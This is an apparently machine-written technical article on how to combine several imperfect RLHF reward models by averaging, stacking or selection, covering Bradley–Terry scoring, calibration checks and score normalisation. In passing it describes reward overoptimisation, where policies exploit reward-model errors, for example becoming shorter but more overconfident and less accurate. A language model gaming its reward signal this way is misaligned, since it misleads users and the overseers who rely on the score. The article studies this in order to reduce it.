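# Averaging, Stacking or Selecting Reward Models When None Is Correct

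## Reward models, candidate sets and the three options

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that scores a response y to a prompt x, where a higher score represents a response that people would like better. Developers of large language models train reward models on human judgements and then use the scores to improve the language model, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one component of a longer process. Other components teach the model to follow instructions, or reward answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. Learned reward models are used where no such check exists, for example to judge whether an explanation is clear or a tone is kind.

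A developer can easily end up with several reward models that fit the available judgements about equally well but disagree about new responses, and have good reason to think that all of them are wrong somewhere. The developer can average the models with weights based on their credibility, choose weights so that the combination best predicts fresh judgements, or use only one model. Statisticians have studied this choice for decades, mostly for prediction. Reward models add a complication, because training a language model on the combined score pushes it towards responses that the score overrates.

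### From comparisons to scores

Most people find it hard to write an ideal answer but fairly easy to pick the better of two, so raters see a prompt with two responses and choose one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes the usual way to turn these choices into a reward model. The developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

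Something must connect that number to the raters' choices, and the standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that raters prefer response a to response b with probability

P(a over b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response has a 50% chance of being chosen if the two scores are equal, 73% if its score is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data. If the developer trained only the last layer, this would be an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

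The formula uses only the differences between scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant C(x) to all the scores for a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, which is harmless with one reward model but complicates combining the scores of several.

### Optimising a policy against the scores

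The policy is the language model that the developer wants to improve, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses. Developers use a reward model to improve it in two main ways.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The system draws n responses, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. A larger n means harder optimisation, which is usually measured by the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, in units called nats. The standard formula for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which Eisenstein and colleagues treat as an upper bound. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) increased n from 1,000 to 60,000, which raised the KL divergence by only about 4 nats, from about 6 to about 10.

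Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Training raises the expected score and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π_ref:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Lambert derives the exact solution to this problem, a policy in which π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). A one-point lead in score therefore multiplies a response's odds against its rival by e^(1/β). That factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, where even a modest lead makes the policy almost always favor the higher-scoring response.

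The overseers care about the true reward r*, the score they would endorse, but nobody observes it directly. Experimenters replace it with a stronger "gold" reward model, which they use to label the comparisons and later to evaluate the result. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the optimised score still rises while the true reward falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define it in nearly these words in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, and Gao and colleagues had already measured it under both methods. In Lambert's view, RLHF can never fully solve this problem, because a learned score is at best a stand-in for the real objective.

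More data helps, but slowly. In a simplified mathematical model, Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward can grow no faster than roughly the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, however large a KL divergence the developer allows. Squaring the number of comparisons would then raise the achievable gain by about 40%. Their experimental results, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, fit that form closely. Collecting labels until one reward model is good enough may therefore be a slow way to settle a disagreement between reward models.

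### Where several candidates come from

The candidate set is the set of reward models under consideration, r_1 to r_K. The easiest way to get one is to train the same model several times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten reward models trained under identical conditions, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20. For the response the benchmark marks as better, the median variance across the ten models ran from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts, a standard deviation of about 2 points. Part of that variance could come from the harmless constant C(x). But the gap between the better and the worse response also varied, so the models sometimes ranked the two responses differently, though much less so on reasoning prompts.

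Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. The standard deviation of their accuracy on held-out comparisons was about one percentage point or less. But when each model picked the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on the summarisation and dialogue tasks. The choice among such candidates changes what the policy learns, even though their held-out accuracy is nearly the same.

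Candidates also differ because developers build them on different base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored single-word answers with ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. On prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and ability higher, while the Gemma-based ones ranked words about love and friendship higher. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma. The researchers traced the difference to the word probabilities of the pretrained models. They also found it when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings.

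Training on different data is the more obvious way to get different candidates. A well-known public dataset from Anthropic has one part in which raters chose the more helpful response and another in which they chose the less harmful one. Training one reward model on each part gives two candidates whose scores will conflict whenever a user asks for something dangerous.

The deepest disagreements are about what a choice expresses. Suppose raters compare two short clips of a vehicle driving to a destination. The usual assumption, called partial return, is that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. On a rival theory, they prefer the clip with less regret, the one that departs less from the best available course of action. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adds a third theory, that raters look at how much the prospects improved between the start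 and the end of the clip. The theory a developer assumes affects the reward function that is learned. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that, with unlimited data generated by regret, learning under the regret theory identifies the set of optimal policies. Learning under partial return has no such guarantee, even when the data follow partial return. The regret theory also did better with choices by real people, although the tests did not use deep learning.

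These sources produce different kinds of candidate. Models trained with different random seeds are estimates of the same thing, so it doesn't make sense to ask how much one believes each. That question does make sense for models based on different theories of choice, because the theories make incompatible claims about people.

### Closed, complete and open settings

Statisticians sort problems of this sort by where the truth lies relative to the candidates. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the standard definitions, with an M for the list of models:

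- In the closed setting (M-closed), the true model is one of the candidates, and the analyst does not know which.
- In the complete setting (M-complete), the true model exists outside the list. The analyst can conceive of it but works with the candidates anyway, because they are easier to compute with or to explain.
- In the open setting (M-open), the analyst knows that the true model is outside the list and cannot write it down, for lack of time, knowledge or computing power.

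Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, define the open setting more strictly, as one where no true model can even be conceptualised. They also note that prior weights are awkward to interpret outside the closed setting. A prior weight usually means a degree of belief that a candidate is true, but here the analyst believes that none is. Le and Clarke suggest reading it as "a sort of pseudo-belief", the weight one would give the candidate in advance as a way of predicting the data.

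Reward modelling is normally open, meaning that none of the candidate models is correct. One reason is the Bradley–Terry assumption that preferences follow from a single score for each response. Raters may choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A, perhaps because a different quality decides each comparison. No scores can reproduce that cycle, since they would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

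Pooled choices can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when every rater follows it. Suppose half the raters choose at random, which is the model with equal scores, and the other half follow it with a lead of ln 9 for A over B and again for B over C. The second half choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 98.8% of the time. In the pooled data, these rates are 70%, 70% and 74.4%. But any single reward function that gives 70% for the first two pairs must give 84.5% for A over C, because the odds multiply under Bradley–Terry. A bigger network or a longer list of candidates does not help, because the mismatch comes from assuming that one set of scores produced all the choices.

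Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the criterion the rater was using, or ordinary human inconsistency. They argue that preference learning nearly always involves hidden context. They also prove that, when all pairs are equally likely to be compared, the fitted scores rank responses by how often each beats the alternatives on average, a voting rule known as the Borda count. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The comparisons record how many users prefer a response but not how strongly, so the reward model scores that information lower even though it determines whether a minority can afford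 college.

In principle, we can conceive of the true model as a separate reward function for each type of rater, which would make the setting complete. But the usual data cannot supply the details. According to a result cited in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), choices between two responses do not reveal the hidden types of rater, and rankings of three or more are necessary. Stable reward functions may not even exist. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with his book, Lambert lists the conditions under which a single utility function can represent a person's preferences, including that the preferences are complete and transitive. He argues that essentially none of them hold in RLHF, where preferences drift during and after labelling and shift with the framing of the question. If he is right, the setting is open even in Le and Clarke's strict sense.

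In experiments with a gold reward model, the researcher has access to the true reward, so the setting is complete at worst. Much of the evidence on optimisation comes from such experiments, so applying it to human raters requires some caution.

### Three options and two jobs

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) averages the candidates' predictions by credence, weighting each candidate in proportion to its prior probability times the likelihood of the data under it. BMA suits the closed setting. In other settings, as Yao and colleagues explain, the weights concentrate on a single candidate as data accumulate.

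Stacking chooses non-negative weights that sum to one so that the combined prediction does best on comparisons the candidates were not trained on. It does not involve judging which candidate is true. The usual measure is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the combination gave to the rater's choice. Because the combination is scored as a whole, a candidate that is mediocre alone can receive weight if it offsets the others' mistakes.

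Selection keeps one candidate and discards the rest. Yao and colleagues warn that it can be unstable and waste information, though it takes little compute and leaves only one model to inspect. A refinement called routing selects a candidate separately for each prompt or comparison.

The best option depends on what the combination is for. It may be used to predict human judgements, for instance to estimate what share of users would favour one response over another, or as a target, a score for best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning to increase. Even the arithmetic differs between these uses. In statistics, BMA and stacking mix predicted probabilities, while an optimiser needs one number per response, which usually means mixing scores.

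The effect of a mistake differs even more between prediction and optimisation. Badly overrating a strange, rare response barely lowers a predictor's accuracy, because the response hardly ever turns up, but optimising against the same scores makes that response common. Liu and colleagues conclude that held-out accuracy on comparisons is not enough to guarantee a good policy, and Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

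### A running example

Suppose a policy can answer a prompt either briefly or in detail. Half the raters want the brief answer and half want the detailed one.

Candidate 1 scores the brief answer ln 4 = 1.386 higher than the detailed one. Since σ(ln 4) = 4/5, it predicts that 80% of raters will choose the brief answer. Candidate 2 gives the detailed answer the same lead, so it predicts that 20% will choose the brief one. These candidates could come from two rating teams of equal size, one where 80% of raters prefer short answers and one where 80% prefer long ones. Each candidate is correct about its own team but not about the raters as a whole. Half of all raters choose the brief answer, so Candidate 1's prediction is 30 percentage points too high and Candidate 2's is 30 points too low.

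A third reward model that scored both answers equally would predict the 50% split exactly, but the developer does not have one. It would also describe these people poorly, since none of them is indifferent. The split also does not determine whether the policy should always answer briefly, always answer in detail, alternate, or ask the user which they want.

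## Before combining: could any candidate be right, and are the scores comparable?

Two steps come before choosing weights. The first is to test each reward model on comparisons held out from its training, which helps show whether any weighting could work. The second is to put the scores on a common scale. Otherwise, differences in scale can determine which response gets the highest minimum or average score, regardless of its quality.

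### Calibration on held-out comparisons

A reward model predicts how raters will choose between any two responses. In the running example, Candidate 1 predicts that 80% of raters will choose the brief answer. A model is calibrated if raters choose the favoured response about 80% of the time in pairs where it predicts 80%, and likewise for other percentages.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the forecasts into bins, measures the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. Datasets list the chosen response first, so if the pairs were used in that order, the first response would always win. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by entering every pair twice, in both orders and with opposite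 labels. The models whose calibration it examined most closely had an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench, a public test set for reward models. The smaller ones made more forecasts near 50% and were slightly overconfident in their other forecasts.

A reward model can have a low ECE and still be useless. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that a predictor can reach zero by always predicting the dataset's average. With every pair entered twice, that average is exactly 50%, so a reward model that gave every response the same score would have an ECE of zero. The developer should therefore also check the log score or the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (coded 0 or 1). The constant-score model gets a Brier score of 0.25, and an informative one should get less.

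Good calibration on a benchmark is also weak evidence that a model predicts people's preferences well. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where each model picks the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models were usually more accurate, but the link was weaker for maths and precise instructions than for safety and staying on topic. These benchmarks mark one response as right, so a model's 70% forecasts can match the labels 70% of the time and still be poor estimates of how many raters would agree.

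### Residuals by length, format and topic

A model can also be calibrated on average but miscalibrated in every group. Suppose it predicts that 70% of raters will choose the longer response, both for factual questions and for essays. If the real rates are 50% for factual questions and 90% for essays, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the model is perfectly calibrated overall.

A developer can check a candidate by looking at its residuals, which are the outcomes minus the predicted probabilities. If the candidate is right, its residuals should average about zero in any group that the developer defines by the prompt and the responses. Here they average −20 percentage points on factual questions and +20 on essays. The developer can also group comparisons by topic, by the difference in length between the responses, or by whether the responses use lists or prose. Averages from small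 groups are noisy, though. With 400 comparisons split evenly between the two outcomes, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points.

Grouping existing comparisons doesn't isolate a cause, since longer answers are often also more complete. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs that differ mainly in one feature. They had a language model rewrite a response to add a feature such as jargon, then rewrite it back, so that both versions had the same traces of machine editing. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the four reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The models did worst on jargon and vagueness, with conflicts more than half the time.

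The models did best on list structure, at about 15%, even though they chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, because people liked the lists too. So a strong preference for a feature is not an error in itself, and the developer needs human judgements of the same pairs to tell whether it is one.

The signs of the residuals show whether weighting can help. A weighted average with non-negative weights that sum to one always lies between the lowest and highest predictions. If 50% of raters choose the longer answer and the candidates predict 60%, 65% and 75%, the residuals all have the same sign and no such average can reach 50%, so the developer has to add or repair a candidate. In the running example, the predictions of 80% and 20% are on either side of the true 50%, so weighting can work.

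One repair is to add training pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature is marked as worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models this way and cut the average rate of conflict from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in RewardBench performance. This modest gain may not hold once a language model is optimised against the reward model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's scores and trained a small language model on the result. Its responses got shorter as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions, and neither of these two changes appeared without the penalty.

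Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a repair that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere or lowered the true reward. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every test response. They recommend also testing on responses from optimised policies and tracking features that the repair did not target. The held-out comparisons for a candidate set should therefore include responses that best-of-n sampling picks under each candidate, with fresh human labels.

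### A more flexible reference model

Residuals only reveal errors in groups that somebody thought to define. A broader check is to train a flexible model on the same comparisons and see whether it predicts held-out choices better than the candidates do. This model can be a network that takes both responses as input together and outputs a probability directly, without expressing preferences as differences between scores.

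*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley–Terry training fits scores to minimize the average KL divergence between the true choice rates and the predicted probabilities, over the pairs that the data compares. With enough data and a large enough network, training finds scores that reproduce the true rates exactly if any exist, and the closest approximation otherwise. A candidate's expected log score is below the best possible by exactly its average divergence from the true rates. The reference cannot beat the best possible score, so its lead over a candidate is, apart from sampling noise, a lower limit on the candidate's divergence.

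The reference model's lead can be tiny even when the Bradley–Terry model is false. In the earlier mixture of raters, 70% choose A over B, 70% choose B over C, and 74.4% choose A over C. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry scores predict about 66%, 66% and 79%. Every prediction is about 4 points off, but the average loss in log score is about 0.0045 nats per comparison. Even a perfect reference model would need about 1,800 held-out comparisons for its lead to reach two standard errors. A few hundred comparisons without a clear winner are therefore weak evidence that a candidate is right.

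If the reference wins, the developer should also train a single-score model of the same size. If that model does just as well, the candidates were too small or badly trained, and the new model should be added to the set. If only the pairwise model wins, no single reward function is right. Adding reward functions for different kinds of rater might still help, as it would with the mixture above. The setting is then complete if the developer can specify such a mixture, and open otherwise.

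If no alternative beats a candidate and its residuals show no apparent pattern, the developer can treat the setting as closed for now, but only for responses like the ones tested. The source of the pairs also matters. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits automatically when, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come independently from two sources, such as a strong language model and a weak one. The score that training recovers is then the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the first source to its probability under the second. A candidate could pass every test on such data because of how the dataset was built, without having learned anything about people's preferences.

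### Uncertainty about one reward, or disagreement between people

Candidates can disagree because there is too little data to identify a reward that people share, or because people want different things. To tell these apart, the developer needs several people to judge the same pair. If nine out of ten raters choose A while the candidates split evenly, people mostly agree, and more comparisons of that kind should bring the candidates into agreement. If the raters split five to five, more data will only measure the split more precisely. Asking the same raters again a week later also helps, since some splits come from people who have no settled view and answer inconsistently.

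When people's preferences really do differ, the developer has to decide what to estimate, and testing the candidates can't settle that choice. Liu and colleagues list as options an average utility, a separate utility for each subgroup, a personalised utility, and an aggregate designed to be robust.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose keeping the disagreement. The developer holds a set of reward functions with non-negative weights α_1 to α_K that sum to one, and each function votes for the response it scores higher. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the weighted share of votes matches the share of annotators who prefer that response. The error is the average of

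(Σ α_k · 1[r_k(x, a) > r_k(x, b)] − p*(x, a, b))²,

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and p* is the share of annotators who prefer a.

In the running example, equal weights give each answer half the vote, which matches the raters' split exactly. A candidate's whole vote goes to the answer it favors, so Candidate 1's forecast of 80% has the same effect as a forecast of 100%. If three quarters of the raters came from the first team, 65% of all raters would choose the brief answer, and the matching weights would be 0.65 and 0.35 instead of 0.75 and 0.25. The weights match the raters' overall choices rather than the team sizes, which pairwise choices cannot reveal.

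Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of reward functions proportional to 1/ε can reduce the error to ε. But finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt with every share known, so probably no fast method exists. They therefore train the functions one at a time, fitting each to the error left by the earlier ones and then readjusting the weights.

On four datasets, sets of two to four functions usually did better than any single reward function could, and the gains tapered off at around six. The comparison favors the sets, because the single function was also limited to all-or-nothing votes, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict an even split. Even for a perfect set, chance alone contributes 0.0625 to the measured error when there are four annotators per pair and the population is evenly split.

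Pairwise calibration also covers only pairs, so it doesn't ensure that the total weight of the functions ranking a response first among ten matches the share of people who would. Its main practical consequence is that the developer doesn't have to combine the scores. They can train a separate policy on each function, then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or sample one according to the weights. Training one policy on a combined score still requires making the scores comparable.

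### The free constant

Since Bradley–Terry training leaves the level of the scores free, each candidate k comes with its own arbitrary constant C_k(x). The constants cannot change which response has the highest mean score. For any two responses a and b,

(1/K) Σ [(r_k(x, a) + C_k(x)) − (r_k(x, b) + C_k(x))] = (1/K) Σ [r_k(x, a) − r_k(x, b)].

Shifting a reward model's scores by an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every gap between the responses' mean scores unchanged, so the same response wins. This also holds for unequal weights, as long as they are the same for every response to the prompt. Lamparth and colleagues note that such a shift also leaves the optimal policy unchanged in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

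The minimum has no such protection. In this example, the only change is that 5 is added to both of Model 2's scores:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A, original | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Response B, original | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Response A, shifted | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Response B, shifted | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 2 |

The minimum picks B before the shift and A after it, although both versions of Model 2 predict exactly the same human choices. After the shift, Model 1 gives both responses the lower score, so its scores alone determine the minimum. The mean ties A and B both before and after the shift.

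The same shift can also change which response has the higher median. Suppose a third model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. The medians are then 1 for A and 2 for B before the shift, but 3 and 2 after it. In the two-model example, the shift also reverses the choice when the standard deviation across models is subtracted as a penalty for disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues call the median and the minimum "meaningless" when models have different constants.

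### Unequal spread

The mean has a different weakness. Suppose Model 1's scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 10 and Model 2's have a standard deviation of 1. If we measure each model's preference in its own standard deviations, as Δz_1 and Δz_2, the gap between two responses in the equal-weight average is

(10 · Δz_1 + 1 · Δz_2)/2.

Model 1 has ten times the effective weight of Model 2, so when they disagree, the combined score favors Model 2's choice only if Model 2's preference is more than ten times as strong as Model 1's, with each measured on its own model's scale.

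With three centred models, the one with the widest spread of scores usually gives a response the highest or lowest score, so the median tends to come from one of the other two. The minimum is usually the wide model's score when that model scores a response low, but rarely when it scores it high.

But unlike the constant, the spread of the scores is informative. In any candidate, a one-point lead predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the higher-scoring response. If every candidate is calibrated, the scores already share a unit, and a model with a wider spread correctly predicts more agreement among raters. If a candidate is overconfident, the developer can multiply its scores by the single number that gives the best log score on held-out comparisons. Spread can also depend on how consistent the raters are. In a common model that Liu and colleagues describe, raters share the same underlying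 reward, but some follow it more consistently than others. A reward model trained on the more consistent raters' choices has more widely spread scores, even though those raters don't care more about the differences between responses.

### Three remedies

Eisenstein and colleagues deal with the constant during training. They penalise the square of the sum of each pair's scores, which amounts to minimising

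−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one and η is small. Scores of 7 and 5 become 1 and −1, with the same difference. (Their paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would push the sums away from zero. *RewardUQ* has it in a loss to be minimised, and calls it a crucial step that people often overlook.)

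This remedy requires the developer to train the candidates, so it can't be used on a reward model downloaded already trained. It assumes that the centring carries over to new prompts and that the midpoint of a compared pair means the same thing for every candidate. The second assumption fails if one candidate was trained on pairs of excellent answers and another on pairs of poor ones. The remedy also doesn't correct differences in the spread of scores. Models trained on ratings of individual responses don't need this centring, because those ratings set the level of the scores.

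Standardising works on reward models that are already trained. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) subtracts each model's mean score and divides by a scale factor, normally the standard deviation of its scores. Both are computed on a calibration set not used for training, search or final evaluation. The method assumes that equal gaps in a model's scores mean equal gaps in quality, and that every candidate's scores should have the same spread. The second assumption is doubtful for a candidate whose scores barely distinguish between responses, because standardising inflates its noise.

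Afrin and Shihab also point out that subtracting one overall mean doesn't remove offsets that vary by prompt. Those offsets can also distort the spread. Suppose a model's offsets vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 10, while its scores for any one prompt vary by 1. Its total standard deviation is about 10, so standardising shrinks the differences that matter, those within a prompt, to about 0.1. A model with the same preferences but no varying offsets keeps a spread of 1 and gets ten times the weight in the mean. Centring each prompt first is better. This means scoring the same sample of reference responses with every candidate and subtracting each candidate's average for that prompt. It removes C_k(x) exactly but requires extra scoring, and zero then means "as good as a typical reference response" for every candidate.

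If even the gaps within one model's scores are unreliable, Afrin and Shihab suggest isotonic calibration. The developer collects a common target, such as human quality ratings of individual responses, and uses held-out data to fit a rising step function from each model's raw scores to that target. This requires only that the raw scores put responses in the right order, both within and across prompts. Constants that vary between prompts break the order across prompts, so this method also needs centred scores. It also needs ratings, which comparisons alone don't supply. Converting scores to ranks would avoid the need for ratings, but Afrin and Shihab note that ranks alone do not justify adding one model's numbers to another's.

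Isotonic calibration has a further drawback for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The fitted function is normally flat beyond the highest score in the calibration set, so it gives the same value to all responses that score above that point, which are the ones optimisation is likely to find.

Rescaling the reward also changes how hard the developer is optimising. Multiplying the reward by c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the KL penalty β by c. A developer who divides all the scores by 5 must also divide β by 5 to keep the same policy. Combining rules compared at one fixed β may therefore differ in how much optimisation they apply.

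## Averaging by credence, and why it turns into selection

Bayesian model averaging uses credences as weights. A developer who is 70% confident in one reward model and 30% confident in another would train the policy on 0.7 · r_1 + 0.3 · r_2. A short proof shows that this is optimal, but its premises mostly fail in reward modelling. The usual formula for the credences also puts almost all the weight on one candidate when there is plenty of data, so a developer who sets out to average usually ends up selecting.

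### The case for the weighted mean

Ramachandran and Amir proved the result in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) for systems that infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. They start with a prior over reward functions, assume that the expert is more likely to choose actions that lead to more reward, and use Bayes' rule to get a probability for each reward function. For a choice between two options, their assumption about the expert reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

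The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counted less. For a fixed policy this is a weighted sum of the rewards in the different states, so it is linear in the reward function. Averaging a policy's value over the possible reward functions therefore gives the same number as computing its value under the average reward function:

E[V(π, R)] = V(π, E[R]).

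The policy that is best for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected true value. It also has the smallest expected shortfall relative to the policy one would choose knowing the true reward. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same step and calls this expected shortfall Bayesian regret.

The result carries over to language models, even with a KL penalty. If the credences w_k sum to one, then

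Σ w_k · (E_π[r_k] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) = E_π[Σ w_k r_k] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

so training on the weighted mean score maximises the expected penalised reward. In best-of-n sampling, the response with the highest weighted mean is the best bet among the n.

The first premise is that exactly one candidate is the true reward. Only then is Σ w_k r_k the expected value of r*.

The credences also have to be right. Ramachandran and Amir assume a known prior and a correct description of how the expert chooses. In the running example, the two candidates have equal and opposite preferences, so moving Candidate 1's credence from 51% to 49% switches the policy from brief answers to detailed ones.

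The candidates must also share a scale. If the developer multiplied Candidate 2's scores by ten, the detailed answer would win unless Candidate 2's credence was below 1/11.

The last premise is that no more information will come. Suppose there is a single user, whom one of the two candidates describes correctly. With even credences, the two answers have the same mean score, and each scores ln 4 below the better answer half the time, an average shortfall of 0.69 points. A clarifying question would remove that shortfall, so it is worth asking if it inconveniences the user by less than 0.69 points. Comparing the two answers' mean scores omits this benefit of asking.

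The proof also assumes that expected value is the goal. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome has reason to reject the weighted mean even if the other premises hold.

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour also choose between averaging and selection. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that some use the mean reward function and others the single most probable one. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean, because the probability distribution over reward functions usually has several peaks and the highest one represents the rest poorly.

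### What a credence means when every candidate is false

In the open setting the first premise fails, and it is unclear what the weights are credences in. Le and Clarke's pseudo-beliefs are one answer. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews another, which treats Bayes' rule as the solution to an optimisation problem that makes sense even if all the models are false. For a set of fixed candidates and data D, the credence weights are the ones that minimise

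Σ w_k · (−log p(D | M_k)) + KL(w ‖ prior).

The first term is the average misfit of the candidates, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior weights. Anyone who accepts this trade-off can use the weights without believing that any of the models is correct.

The formula also shows why the weights concentrate. The first term grows with the number of comparisons, but the second can't exceed log K if the K candidates start with equal weights. With enough data the first term dominates, and because it is an average of the candidates' misfits, it is smallest when all the weight is on the candidate with the least misfit. The formula measures each candidate's misfit separately, so it doesn't account for errors that cancel between candidates.

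One could instead read a weight as the probability that a candidate is the closest to the truth in KL divergence. This reading is coherent, but it doesn't justify the weighted mean. A developer can be 99% sure that Candidate 1 is the closest and still have little reason to trust its scores. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar point about automated research, and recommends keeping separate evidence on whether the models are adequate. For reward models, that evidence would include the residuals and the comparison with a more flexible reference model.

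### Computing the weights

Bayes' rule gives

w_k = p(M_k) · p(D | M_k) / Σ_j p(M_j) · p(D | M_j).

For a reward model that is already trained, p(D | M_k) is the product of σ(r_k(x, chosen) − r_k(x, rejected)) over the comparisons. The developer should use held-out comparisons, since a candidate that memorised its training data would otherwise get an undeserved lead. If the candidate still has uncertain parameters θ, the developer averages the likelihood over their prior:

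p(D | M_k) = ∫ p(D | θ, M_k) · p(θ | M_k) dθ.

Statisticians call this the marginal likelihood, and it is hard to compute for a large network. Yao and colleagues describe a substitute called pseudo-BMA, which multiplies the probabilities the model gives each data point when fitted to all the others.

For two candidates with equal priors, the logarithm of the odds is a sum over comparisons:

log(w_1 / w_2) = Σ d_i,

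where d_i is Candidate 1's log score on comparison i minus Candidate 2's. If the comparisons are independent and d_i has mean μ and standard deviation s, then after n comparisons the log odds have mean nμ and standard deviation s√n. Both numbers grow with n, and because the odds are the exponential of the sum, even modest values of either produce extreme weights.

The weights assume that the comparisons are independent. Entering every comparison twice, as in the calibration check, squares the odds without adding information, so the developer should compute the weights on the original dataset. Including many comparisons from the same rater or prompt has a similar but milder effect.

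### Concentration on one candidate

Suppose one candidate's log score is better by 0.01 nats per comparison on average. This is a small edge, about the advantage of forecasting 70% rather than 63% when 70% of raters choose a response. After 100 comparisons, the typical odds in its favor are e^1, or 2.7 to 1. They grow to e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, after 1,000 comparisons and to about 10^43 to 1 after 10,000.

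This is desirable in the closed setting, where the winner is the true model, but in the open setting the winner is only the closest candidate, and a combination might do better. Suppose 60% of the raters in the running example come from the team that prefers brief answers. Then 56% of all raters choose the brief answer, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two candidates predict this exactly. But Candidate 1 has an edge of 0.12 · ln 4 = 0.17 nats per comparison, so after 100 comparisons the typical odds in its favour are about 17 million to 1. BMA then predicts that 80% of raters will choose the brief answer, and more data makes the weights more extreme. This forecast loses 0.147 nats per comparison relative to the truth, while a plain average of the two candidates loses 0.007.

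*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) describes the same behaviour for the parameters of a single model. In large samples, predicting with the Bayesian posterior amounts to predicting with the best-fitting parameter values alone, even if the model describes the data badly.

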